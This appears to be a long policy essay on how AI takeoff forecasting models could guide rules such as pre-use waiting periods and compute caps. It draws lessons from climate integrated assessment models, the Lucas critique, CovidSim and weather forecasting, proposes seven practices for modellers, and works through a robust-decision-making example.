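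A waiting period can remove only what AI contributes to research. When AI speeds up research by 1.2 times, losing 40 percent of its contribution lowers the pace by 7 percent. When AI speeds up research tenfold, losing the same share lowers the pace by 36 percent. A compute cap takes away computing power no matter how little of the research AI does. A policymaker worried about 2027 might therefore prefer a cap, while one worried about what follows the Superhuman AI Researcher has a stronger reason to want a waiting period.

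According to Tadepalli, computing power for experiments probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, and this also favours a compute cap. If so, AI has contributed less than Lifland and colleagues supposed, so making companies use older AI would slow them less and limiting their experiments would slow them more.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models an extreme case in which computing power for experiments is the only input to research on algorithms. This rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon. In such a model, a waiting period would have no effect. A cap on the share of computing power used for research would set progress back once, while a limit on buying chips would slow progress for as long as it lasted.

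The ranking of Anthropic's two voluntary steps also depends on how progress resumes after an interruption. In Lifland's results, a 14-day wait throughout takeoff gains several times as much time as one six-week delay to pretraining. If progress instead resumed at its old rate, which is one of AI Impacts' two assumptions, the delay to pretraining would gain the full six weeks, compared with two to four weeks from the wait. A company that postponed a run could provide some evidence by publishing how far its next model fell short of the trend.

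Two rules with the same simulated delay can also differ in value. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but would require the company to release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Patel argues that public use would help developers find and correct alignment problems. The AI Futures Model would simulate this rule as an ordinary 90-day wait, and because it measures only dates, its results would leave out this benefit.

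## How large models have served policy in climate, economics and epidemics

Takeoff models have not been tested against a real takeoff, but governments have used other large models full of guesses for decades. In 1993 Levins wrote that very large models of biomes (ecosystems on the scale of a forest or a grassland), the world economy and epidemics had not been conspicuously more precise than simple ones. He offered no data for this comparison, but he argued that some important variables are hard to measure. For instance, a model of an epidemic may have to include how medical bureaucracies react as the disease spreads. Such models have a mixed record, and their size explains little of it.

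### Putting a price on carbon

Climate economists use integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the climate with a model of the economy. These models calculate how emissions build up in the atmosphere, how much they warm the planet and how much that warming reduces economic output. The results give the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one extra ton of carbon dioxide, expressed in today's money.

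Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called these models "close to useless" for analysing policy. His first target was the discount rate, which converts future losses into present ones. The usual formula is

R = δ + ηg

Here δ is how much less people value the future simply because it is later, g is the growth of consumption, and η is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. William Nordhaus, who built one of the first such models, set δ at 1.5 percent and η at 2. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government, argued on ethical grounds for a δ of about zero and set η at 1. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, Nordhaus's discount rate is 5.5 percent and Stern's is 2 percent. At those rates, $1,000 of damage 100 years from now is worth about $5 today to Nordhaus and $138 to Stern. Nordhaus's results implied a carbon cost of $20 a ton or less, and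 Stern's implied more than $200. Pindyck thought each man would have reached roughly the other's answer if he had used the other's inputs.

The discount rate is partly a moral choice, so no measurement could settle it. The damage function, which relates warming to lost output, is a factual matter, but Pindyck found no theory or data behind the equations modellers used. They typically chose parameters that gave a loss of a few percent of GDP at 4°C of warming. Nordhaus supported his damage function by citing a report from the UN's climate panel, which had based its figures on a survey of models like his.

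The choice of damage equation matters most at levels of warming nobody has experienced. Suppose one modeller makes damage grow roughly with the square of warming and another with the cube, and both set the loss at 4 percent of GDP for 4°C. At 2°C their estimates differ by half a percentage point. At 8°C the first predicts a loss of 14 percent and the second 25 percent. Forecasters who extend the time horizon trend have the same difficulty.

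The climate half of these models has better science behind it, but it also contains a feedback loop. If doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would by itself warm the planet by λ₀, and feedbacks such as melting ice return a fraction f of any warming as further warming, the total is

λ = λ₀/(1 − f)

With λ₀ at 1.2°C, the total is 3°C if f is 0.6, 4°C if it is 0.7 and 6°C if it is 0.8. The same error in f changes the total more as f approaches 1. A takeoff model has a similar weakness when the returns to AI research are close to the threshold for an explosion.

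Some modellers answered that they could attach probability distributions to the uncertain parameters and run Monte Carlo simulations. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, replied that this "would buy us nothing" because nobody knows the right distributions. When he tried three plausible ones for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, they gave very different estimates of how much avoiding that warming is worth. "Nothing" is too strong, because the simulations can still show which guesses a result depends on, but he is right that they cannot supply missing knowledge.

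Pindyck also worried that a computer model makes weak reasoning look scientific. His example was the *Limits to Growth* simulations of the early 1970s, which projected economic collapse as the world ran out of oil, copper and other resources. The simulations left out prices, which rise as a resource gets scarce and lead people to use less of it and look for substitutes. Pindyck noted that the real prices of most resources had fallen over the following 40 years. Work on the parameters would not have revealed the mistake, because none of them represented the effect of prices.

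Instead of using large models, Pindyck would ask experts for the probabilities of a few catastrophes. In his example, there is a 20 percent chance that climate change cuts GDP by 10 percent 50 years from now, a 10 percent chance of a 30 percent cut and a 5 percent chance of a 50 percent cut. The expected loss is 7.5 percent of GDP. Dividing the present value of avoiding that loss by the tons of emissions that would have to be eliminated gives a carbon cost. Anyone can check this calculation, though the probabilities are still guesses and the result still depends on the discount rate.

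### What governments did with the numbers

The replies to Pindyck started from a government's need to choose a value for cutting greenhouse gases, even if it leaves out the models. As Metcalf and Stock (2017) recount in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, the US agency that sets fuel-economy standards decided in 2006 to put no value on these cuts because the published estimates varied so much. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, ruling that the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a ton, the average of a $14 estimate of global damage and a figure of zero for damage to the United States alone. Later that year it recommended $33 for global damage, while the Environmental Protection Agency used $40 and $68.

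In 2009 the US government set up a working group to agree on one set of values. It took three integrated assessment models, gave each of them five scenarios for growth and emissions, and ran every combination 10,000 times with different values for how strongly the climate responds. That made 150,000 runs for each of three discount rates. The group gave the models and scenarios equal weight and took no position on which was best. These were its 2016 estimates for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2007 dollars:

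| Discount rate | Result reported | Cost per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Average | $12 |
| 3 percent | Average | $42 |
| 2.5 percent | Average | $62 |
| 3 percent | 95th percentile | $123 |

The 2010 figure for the second row had been $26, so newer versions of the same models raised the central estimate by more than half in six years. Agencies used these values to justify rules on power plants, vehicles and appliances. In 2014 a judge struck down a decision that let a coal mine expand, because the agency had left out the cost of emissions even though it had a tool for estimating that cost.

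Metcalf and Stock compared this process with five alternatives, including a panel of experts. They wanted a method based on the best science that outsiders could reproduce, researchers would update regularly and a court would not find arbitrary. They had already concluded in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (2015) that each alternative failed several of these tests. They expected the uncertainty to last, and thought of the carbon cost mainly as a procedure for revising an estimate.

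Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, distinguishes highly aggregated models, which calculate carbon prices, from models that describe ways of cutting emissions and the effects of warming in detail. The detailed models do not necessarily combine all damage into one figure. Pindyck's criticism applies mainly to the aggregated models. He thought the early models had taught economists a good deal about how emissions lead to damage, but he objected to using them to set a carbon price.

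Pindyck is more convincing about the accuracy of that price, since the working group's own averages vary fivefold with the discount rate. But his critics are right that a regulator who weighs costs against benefits has to use some price. Pindyck partly agreed. He thought there was a case for starting with a carbon tax at the government's figure, which was $21 or $33 a ton at the time, and changing it as people learned more.

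Estimates of the social cost of carbon remained exposed to politics despite an agreed procedure. In March 2017, shortly after the National Academies published a detailed review of how to improve the estimates, President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its reports, according to *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide* in Issues in Science and Technology.

### When a policy changes the people in the model

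Large models of the economy were good at forecasting the next few quarters, and their forecasts could soon be checked against what happened. Climate models cannot make forecasts that can be checked so quickly. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas praised the economic models' short-term forecasts but argued that this success was no evidence that the same models could predict the effects of a policy.

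He began by noting that forecasters seldom trusted a model as published. If an equation had overestimated investment for several quarters, for example, they lowered its constant term by the average error. Because of such corrections, the Wharton model's operators issued better forecasts than its published equations produced. Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott got a similar benefit from much smaller models by letting the parameters drift and giving old data less weight. Their short-term forecasts were good compared with those from fairly sophisticated models with fixed parameters. In these comparisons, correcting for recent errors seems to have mattered more than the size of the model.

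Such corrections do not help forecast the distant future. If a parameter changes at random by about one unit a quarter, an estimate of it will be off by about one unit after one quarter and ten units after a hundred, and the error can grow without limit. A forecaster with an excellent record one quarter ahead can therefore know almost nothing about the next 25 years.

Lucas thought that part of this drift occurred because new policies change what people expect. The parameters describe how people behave, which depends on those expectations. One of his examples was a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, the company pays 14 percent a year for its capital, and the machine loses 15 percent of its value each year. Using it for a year costs $29,000. A permanent 10 percent credit lowers the price of every machine, now and later, so the yearly cost falls by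 10 percent, to $26,100. But if the credit lasts only one year, the company buys the machine for $90,000 and a year later owns something worth $85,000 at the restored full price. The $5,000 loss in value plus $12,600 for capital brings the cost for that year to $17,600.

The company therefore saves $2,900 in the first year under the permanent credit and $11,400 under the temporary one, so the temporary credit gives it far more reason to buy now. The best studies of the time treated every tax change as permanent. Lucas calculated that for a credit that typically lasts one year and then disappears for five, the true effect on investment could be about 4.5 times the standard estimate. He expected more realistic delays to reduce this multiple somewhat.

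Lucas's best-known example concerned inflation. Over many years, output had been higher when inflation was higher, and the large models implied that a government could raise output permanently by keeping inflation permanently higher. Lucas argued that firms produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm partly mistakes general inflation for stronger demand for its own product. Suppose output rises by half a percent for each percentage point of unexpected inflation. In a country used to 2 percent inflation, a year of 4 percent inflation raises output by 1 percent. Once everyone expects 4 percent, the gain disappears, even if the models' equation fitted past data well.

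Economists tried to repair their models instead of discarding them. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* proposed a way to rerun existing large models on the assumption that people understand the new policy, and applied it to two of them. Keynesian economists also questioned how much the problem had mattered in practice, and generally attributed the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s to other causes. Lucas had shown that the error could be large, but estimating its size for a given policy still requires evidence about that policy.

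The tax credit has a close parallel in AI policy. A company has much more reason to keep buying chips during a pause if it expects the pause to end within a year than if it expects the pause to last. The same rule could therefore have different effects depending on what companies believe about it. Lucas thought economists could hope to predict responses only to rules that the public knows and understands. By that reasoning, a fixed 60-day wait is easier to simulate than one that an agency may extend at will.

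### CovidSim and its 940 parameters

In March 2020 a simulation called CovidSim helped turn the British government away from letting the coronavirus spread until most people were immune, and towards suppressing it. Researchers at Imperial College London had adapted it from a model of pandemic influenza. It places simulated people on a map according to population density and lets them infect one another at home, school, university and work, and in the wider community. Users can then simulate closing schools, isolating the sick or quarantining households, and estimate the resulting deaths.

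The program's input files contain 940 parameters, about as close as policymaking has come to Levins' brute-force model. In 2021, researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań published a test of how much these parameters affect the program's results. Many parameters, such as those for vaccination, had no role in the 2020 simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers chose 60 to vary in trial runs and kept the 19 that affected the results most. They then ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios and used Sobol indices to estimate how much of the uncertainty in the results came from each parameter.

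Three parameters together accounted for about half of the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, how far social distancing reduced contacts, and how long people with symptoms took to start isolating. The last two describe how people respond to the policy, which is the sort of parameter Lucas warned about.

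The researchers also found that the results varied more than the inputs. An input's standard deviation was on average 20 percent of its mean. For predicted deaths, the standard deviation was 61 percent of the mean in the first scenario and 39 percent in the second, so the program magnified the uncertainty about threefold and twofold, respectively. In the first scenario, Imperial's original run predicted 8,700 deaths, and the current version of the program predicted 9,500. The new runs averaged nearly twice the current version's figure, and a few predicted five or six times as many deaths as the original run. In the second scenario, a single run reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but other plausible inputs could produce that many in under 200.

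Britain's actual deaths were still clearly above the first scenario's wide range and did not fit the second scenario well. The simulated epidemic started too slowly in both, probably because the virus had begun spreading in Britain earlier than the Imperial team assumed. The test varied 19 parameters but held fixed the starting conditions, the number of people each case infects at the outset, and the intensive-care figures that switched restrictions on and off, so its ranges did not account for errors in those.

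The Imperial team had not offered its figures as a forecast of the death toll. Its main message was that the government would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. A model with two parameters supports the second half of that. If each case at first infects 2.4 other people and nobody changes their behaviour, the standard epidemic equation

z = 1 − e^(−2.4z)

gives the share of people, z, who eventually catch the disease, which is about 88 percent. If 1 percent of them died, Britain would lose almost 600,000 people. People would in fact grow cautious, and the death rate was uncertain, but halving the result still leaves a disaster.

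So the most important conclusion did not depend on most of the 940 parameters. The large model was needed for questions the equation cannot address, such as whether to close schools as well as isolate the sick, and how many intensive-care cases should trigger the closures. Its answers to these questions were the ones that depended most on guesses about behaviour.

### Why weather forecasts got better

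Levins' objection does not hold for weather forecasting. Forecasting centres solve their equations at about half a billion points at each time step, and their forecasts keep improving. According to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015), the range of a useful forecast had been growing by about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. When Europe's main forecasting centre opened in 1976, skill at ten days was "little more than a dream", according to WMO's *Weather and Climate Forecasting*. The centre achieved it in February 2010.

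Meteorologists began with equations they had reason to trust: the laws of motion for fluids, the conservation of mass and energy, and the relation between pressure, density and temperature in a gas. They also need approximations, because clouds and turbulence are often too small for the model's grid, but these supplement the trusted equations. Takeoff modellers don't have the same reason to trust their research equation, which economists devised for much slower growth.

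The other advantage is that forecasters can compare each day's prediction with the actual weather, all over the world. One forecast a day for ten years gives more than 3,600 tests. Bauer and colleagues explain that this lets meteorologists learn which changes improve a model. Each forecast also starts from new satellite and ground observations, so errors do not build up from one day to the next.

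Levins was right that complicated systems can magnify small errors. Weather magnifies them so much that forecasters cannot reliably predict dangerous storms more than a week or two ahead. They therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting points, much as takeoff modellers do with Monte Carlo simulation. But meteorologists can check the spread of results against the weather that follows. If they give a 70 percent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about 70 of them, and if it rains on 40 they know something is wrong with their probabilities. Takeoff modellers have had very few chances to make such checks, and METR's findings at Anthropic surprised them.

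Weather also takes no notice of forecasts or policies, whereas AI companies can react to both.

### Conditions for a useful model

Frequent checking did more to make these models trustworthy than having few parameters. Weather models have an enormous number of variables, but people came to trust them because forecasters corrected them daily. Nobody has been able to test the damage functions in climate economics at high temperatures, though they have only two or three parameters. Takeoff models could gain some trust if their short-range predictions were checked, such as how much AI will help programmers next quarter. But as Lucas's forecasters found, success at such predictions would be little evidence that a model can predict the effects of a policy nobody has tried.

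Untested models still served governments well when all the plausible inputs led to the same decision. Britain had to act against the virus whether 300,000 or 600,000 lives were at stake, and all of the working group's discount rates gave a carbon cost above zero. The models misled people who needed an exact figure or treated a single run as a forecast.

Whether a government could correct its mistakes also mattered. If a carbon tax starts too low, the government can raise it the next year, and the climate responds over decades. An AI takeoff might last 18 months, which leaves time for very few revisions, and a loss of control over AI might be impossible to reverse. A takeoff model therefore has to be right sooner than a climate model, with less evidence to check it against. It is more reliable as support for preparing for automated AI research by the mid-2030s than as a basis for a regulator's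 choice between waiting 60 days and waiting 90.

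## Rules that would keep the models usable for policy

Takeoff modellers have few chances to correct their mistakes against real events, so policymakers depend heavily on how modellers build the simulations and report the results. Military analysts faced this problem long before AI forecasters. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes 1992), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Army, describes an imaginary combat simulation meant to help generals decide which weapons to buy. Its designers include everything that might affect a battle. The program grows to several million lines and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its operators can run only a few cases. Critics then find that small changes in the inputs swing the outcome, the project collapses, and work begins on a successor.

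Bankes thought the trouble began when people used a model they could not check to make predictions. He did not blame the program's size, since simulations of wind tunnels and nuclear explosions were also very large and succeeded because engineers could check them by experiment. He recommended exploratory modelling instead, which reached a wider audience through *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). In this approach, a run shows only what follows from one set of assumptions. The analyst tries many sets, varying the equations as well as the numbers, and looks for conclusions that hold in all of them. The analyst then gives the policymaker an argument in which model runs support some of the steps.

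This suits AI takeoff, where nobody can yet say which model is right. But analysts can't try every plausible model, and Bankes admitted that choosing the cases takes human judgement and gives an imperfect picture. An analyst with a favourite policy could keep exploring until enough cases supported it. Seven rules would make that harder, and AI modellers already follow some of them in part.

### State the question before building

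Modellers often build a general simulation first and look for uses afterwards, and then tend to ask the questions it makes easy to answer. The AI Futures Model was designed to forecast milestones and later used to estimate the effect of waiting periods. It does not represent how a company might time its models around such a rule. This omission could greatly affect the estimate of what the rule would do, though it hardly matters for forecasting milestones.

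To avoid this, the modeller writes down the decision, the options and the result that would change the choice. For example, the modeller might ask whether a 60-day wait or a 15 percent compute cap would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher longer. Bankes would start with the smallest model that can answer the question and add detail only where it could change the answer. The drawback is that the next question may need another model. METR accepted this when it built a small model only to estimate when research would be automated, as did Gan when he built one to study where a company should find computing power for safety research.

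*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, also starts from policy decisions. The think tank listed 25 parameters that could alter major policy choices and cut them to nine. Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 combinations, which it reduced to about ten stories.

Choosing scenarios by their relevance to policy can also bias the result. CFG left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. It considered misuse more important for policy, though it did not think these futures unlikely. A government using the scenarios to decide whether to restrict such models would therefore never see a case in which there was no large-scale misuse for the restriction to prevent.

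### Publish every parameter's source and range

A guess looks the same as a measurement inside a program. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) mentions a model used in British transport policy that requires an input somebody has to make up: how many people will travel in each car 30 years from now.

A public register would list each parameter's value and range, the evidence for them, the person who chose them and the date of the last change. The entry for the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs would contain guesses from one year to about 130 years, and no measurements. Readers could then see that this number deserves less trust than the figure for recent growth in computing power.

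The AI Futures Project comes close to following this rule, since it publishes its values and its reasons for changing them. CFG prints a definition and a reason for each parameter, which already lets outsiders find mistakes. For example, CFG defines a narrow US lead over China as less than a year in its list, but as at least a year in its explanation of the combinations it discarded.

Keeping a register takes staff time, but secrecy is the larger obstacle. AI companies hold the best data on several parameters, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of its acceleration. An outside auditor could inspect the data and publish only a range, which would be less useful than the data itself but better than a company's unsupported figure.

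### Put a sensitivity analysis beside every headline number

Saltelli and colleagues published their five rules in *Nature* during the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. They asked modellers to examine their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, match the model to its purpose, consider how people will use the numbers, and admit ignorance. To examine assumptions, a modeller should vary everything uncertain at once, including the equations. Three of the group did this for forecasts of how much farmland people will irrigate, and found that the estimates varied more than fivefold.

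Without such an analysis, modellers can spend years on details that don't matter. The US Department of Energy assessed a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain with a model made up of 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, because regulators wanted a prediction of safety over a million years. But estimates of how long water takes to seep down to the waste differed by a factor of 1,000. Saltelli and colleagues point out that this one uncertainty made the size of the model irrelevant.

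Sensitivity analysis usually takes little computing time. The standard way to estimate Sobol indices requires running the model N × (k + 2) times, where N is the base sample size and k is the number of parameters. With 33 parameters and a base sample of 1,000, that is 35,000 runs, or less than ten hours at one second each. Varying the equations takes longer, because someone has to write the alternatives. METR and Tadepalli published useful analyses with their models, but no estimate of a waiting period's effect seems to have come with an analysis of what that effect depends on.

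Saltelli has also promoted sensitivity auditing, which checks a model's purpose and presentation as well as its numbers. An auditor asks who wanted the model, what its framing leaves out, and whether its precision is justified. For AI, an auditor would note that Anthropic supplies data that its own safety thresholds depend on, and that the AI Futures Project campaigns for a slowdown. Both facts are reasons for somebody else to check the numbers, though neither makes them wrong. Auditors have interests of their own, and auditing could lead people to judge a result by who produced it.

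The Open University of Catalonia, where Saltelli worked, reported that some modellers criticised the five rules (UOC, 2020). He had expected more objections because he thought many modellers were committed to building ever larger models. His group's suspicion of complexity is too broad as a general principle, since its article's example of success is weather forecasting, which uses some of the largest models in existence. The group also relies on social norms to enforce the rules, though it concedes that few disease modellers have adopted their field's existing guidelines. A government could do more by refusing to consider any forecast published without a sensitivity analysis.

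### Reproduce the main result with a small model

A policymaker who can't follow a large simulation has to take its result on trust. A companion model reduces this problem by reproducing the main result with a few equations. For example, the two-parameter epidemic equation comes within a fifth of the 510,000 British deaths that the Imperial College team estimated in 2020 would occur if the government did nothing. The equation is too rough to confirm the exact figure, but the larger model's estimate was also uncertain. When the team varied one parameter in a limited check, the estimate ranged from 410,000 to 550,000.

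To build a companion, the modeller keeps the three or four most influential parameters, fixes the rest, and compares the small model with the large one over many draws of the parameter values. Some comparisons must include the policy, because a companion that tracks only total effective compute, for instance, could not represent a compute cap. Bankes suggests another method, fitting a simple formula statistically to the large model's results. This is quicker, but the formula may not explain the results.

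METR's small model took about 15 hours to build, so a small model need not take long. It is more a rival to the AI Futures Model than a companion, because its results differ. For waiting periods, the earlier calculation with two steady rates of progress is a rough companion to the full simulation, and its range of delays includes the simulation's four months. Because the calculation assumed a convenient distance to the milestone, the agreement shows only that a short wait can plausibly cause a delay of that size.

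### Have separate teams build rival models

Monte Carlo runs can't expose a mistaken equation, and a modified copy of a model may contain the same mistake. A funder could give at least three teams the same question, milestone definitions and data, and have them keep their equations private until all have submitted results. Each team would then run its model with the others' parameter values, to show whether their forecasts differed because of the parameter values or the equations. At least one team should replace the research equation that most takeoff models share.

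The US working group on the cost of carbon did part of this when it ran three climate models on common scenarios. METR, ronbodkin and Tadepalli have built alternatives to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but nobody appears to have organised such a comparison for AI takeoff.

This is the most expensive of the seven rules, and qualified people are scarce. Even CFG, which wrote scenarios instead of building a simulation, consulted Kokotajlo, Lifland, Davidson and Anson Ho of Epoch AI. A funder would need to recruit people from other fields, such as economists who study research productivity, and accept that they will need time to learn about AI. Separate teams would still depend on the same few measurements from inside AI companies.

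### Record dated predictions and score them

Forecasters who revise their dates every few months may never clearly fail. They can make their forecasts testable by publishing probabilities for near-term outcomes, such as how much AI will help programmers next quarter. A common way to score these is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80 percent to an event that happened scores 0.04, and one who gave it 30 percent scores 0.49.

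The AI Futures Project already publishes probability distributions, but nobody seems to keep a running score for takeoff models.

Scoring forecasts takes little work, but it takes a long time to tell good models from bad ones this way. Suppose a team publishes ten ranges, each with an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome, and only six do. A perfectly calibrated team would do that badly or worse about 12 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence against the model. Sixty out of a hundred would be strong evidence, but collecting a hundred outcomes that don't all depend on the same trend could take years.

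Success with such predictions is also weak evidence about policies. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait is a rare chance to test a prediction about a rule, because each team could say beforehand how much it expects the wait to slow the company. But the expected delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher is only about two weeks, and ordinary variation between AI releases could easily hide it.

### Report ranges and rankings

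A single date or delay suggests more knowledge than the modeller has. Gould and Bostock put a delay of 126 days in their title, but "about four months" would have been easier to defend. Korinek and colleagues did better by publishing three scenarios without probabilities. Lifland and Dean also did better by ranking compute caps against waiting periods.

This rule has drawbacks too. A law has to name a number of days rather than a range, and a forecaster can make a range so wide that it is never wrong. Scoring discourages very wide ranges, and a ranking of policies can still help a legislator choose.

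*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes a way to produce such rankings, called robust decision making. The analyst runs each policy through many simulated futures and calculates its regret in each, meaning how far it falls short of the best available policy for that future. A robust policy has small regret across a wide range of futures. The computer then searches for futures where the policy fails, so that the analyst can improve the policy or warn about those futures. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) states the aim as using computation to make better decisions without needing better predictions.

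Their worked example was a limit on pollution per unit of economic output, which governments would relax if it cost more than 1 percent of GDP. This policy had high regret in 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. Looser limits that governments had to meet at any cost did better, on average, in those 51. Lempert and colleagues calculated that the looser limits were the better choice overall only if each of the 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would put the chance that one of the 51 comes true at just under one in five. Policymakers can debate whether the chance is that high without estimating hundreds of other probabilities.

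They acknowledged that their simulation was too simple for real policy advice. It left out education, for instance, and RAND experts stood in for the people the policy would affect. The method is also limited by its set of futures, since the computer can't find a failure that the simulation can't represent.

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies robust decision making to a takeoff simulation. The AI Futures Model could generate the futures, but it can't yet score policies in them. If the score were months of delay, the strictest rule would always rank first, so the score has to include the losses from delay and how much safer the delay makes AI. Gan's model comes closest to such a score, because it calculates both the risk of catastrophe and the service that customers lose.

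### A decision table for three models

Suppose three teams score three policies by net benefit. The scores are invented, but a waiting period might resemble policy A, whose benefits are large if AI drives research and small if computing power does.

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Largest regret | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4.3 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5.0 |
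| C | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 3.3 |

A's largest regret is 5 points, in Model 3, where it scores 1 and the best policy scores 6. B's largest regret is 4 points, in Model 1, where it scores 4 points less than A. A cautious policymaker who wants to minimize the largest regret therefore chooses B.

Now let w be the weight, or probability, that the policymaker gives Model 1, with the rest split equally between the other two. The expected scores are

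A: 10w + 1.5(1 − w)

B: 6w + 4.5(1 − w)

A is better than B when 4w exceeds 3(1 − w), which means w is more than 3/7, or about 43 percent. The split of the remaining weight between Models 2 and 3 doesn't affect this threshold, because B leads A by 3 points in both. With an equal split, C is the best policy only if w is below 1/13, or about 8 percent.

The average also favours B, but a policymaker learns more from the threshold. Someone who gives Model 1 a weight of 10 percent and someone who gives it 35 percent can agree on B without settling their argument. Someone who gives it 60 percent should choose A, and all three know that they disagree about how much weight Model 1 deserves. The average doesn't show this, because it gives each model a third of the weight.

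An average can also change when nobody has learned anything. If somebody publishes a slightly altered copy of Model 1 with the same scores, A's average rises to 5.75 and B's to only 5.25, so A now looks better. This could easily happen with takeoff models, since several are modifications of one another. The threshold stays at 43 percent, but it now applies to the two copies together.

Ranking policies by their largest regret is flawed in a different way, because an option that nobody picks can change the choice. Adding a policy D that scores 12, 0 and 0 raises B's largest regret to 6, the same as D's, and leaves A's at 5, so the cautious choice switches from B to A. Lempert and colleagues warn that this rule can also give too much importance to improbable disasters, and that participants can manipulate it. The rule is better for finding the cases that need attention than for making the final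 choice.

### Should a policymaker simply weight the models?

A Bayesian, who expresses all uncertainty as probabilities, would find much of this unnecessary. They would have the policymaker give each model a probability, calculate the expected scores and choose the highest. Anyone who chooses B over A to maximise the expected score is treating Model 1 as less than 43 percent likely, and might as well say so. Ignoring probabilities can also lead to foolish choices. Someone 90 percent sure of Model 1 should expect about 9.2 points from A and 5.9 from B, but the smallest-regret rule still selects B.

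In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a related worry that robustness may rely on hidden probabilities. An analyst who says that a policy does well across a "wide range" of futures needs some way to measure that range. Counting simulated futures, for example, gives each one equal weight. Mogensen and Thorstad think defenders of the method may be able to answer this worry.

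Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a policymaker should settle for a policy that does well enough rather than look for the best one. In the table, only B scores at least 4 in every model. If 1 point is enough, A qualifies too, and the rule can no longer be used to choose between them. Mogensen and Thorstad find some support for "well enough" in approval voting, where people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. By analogy, each future is treated as a voter who approves every policy that does well enough in it.

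The main answer to the Bayesian is that nobody has measured the weights. Weather forecasters can weight their models by past accuracy, but takeoff models have almost no track record. Their weights would be guesses too, probably made by the same people who guessed the parameters, and a reader couldn't tell that from an expected score of 5.0. The weights also add up to 100 percent across the three models in the table, although all three may be wrong.

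Scored predictions could gradually supply better weights. Suppose the policymaker starts with a weight of one third on each model. Model 1 predicted a 40 percent chance of a sharp acceleration in AI progress, the other two predicted 20 percent, and the acceleration occurs. Bayes' rule raises Model 1's weight to one half, past the threshold at which the best choice changes from B to A. A policymaker who knew the threshold would see that the decision now depended on one measurement and would have it checked before acting.

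Lempert and colleagues describe their approach as consistent with Bayesian theory, so the two sides are closer than they sound. The difference is that Lempert and colleagues leave the probabilities until the end, when only a few still matter. That order makes sense for AI policy, because it is easier to judge whether Model 1 should get more than 43 percent of the weight than to defend an exact figure for every model. Precision also matters least near the threshold. If the right weight is 50 percent, a policymaker who chooses B gives up only half a point in expectation. The actual loss could be larger, because B scores 4 points less than A if Model 1 is true.
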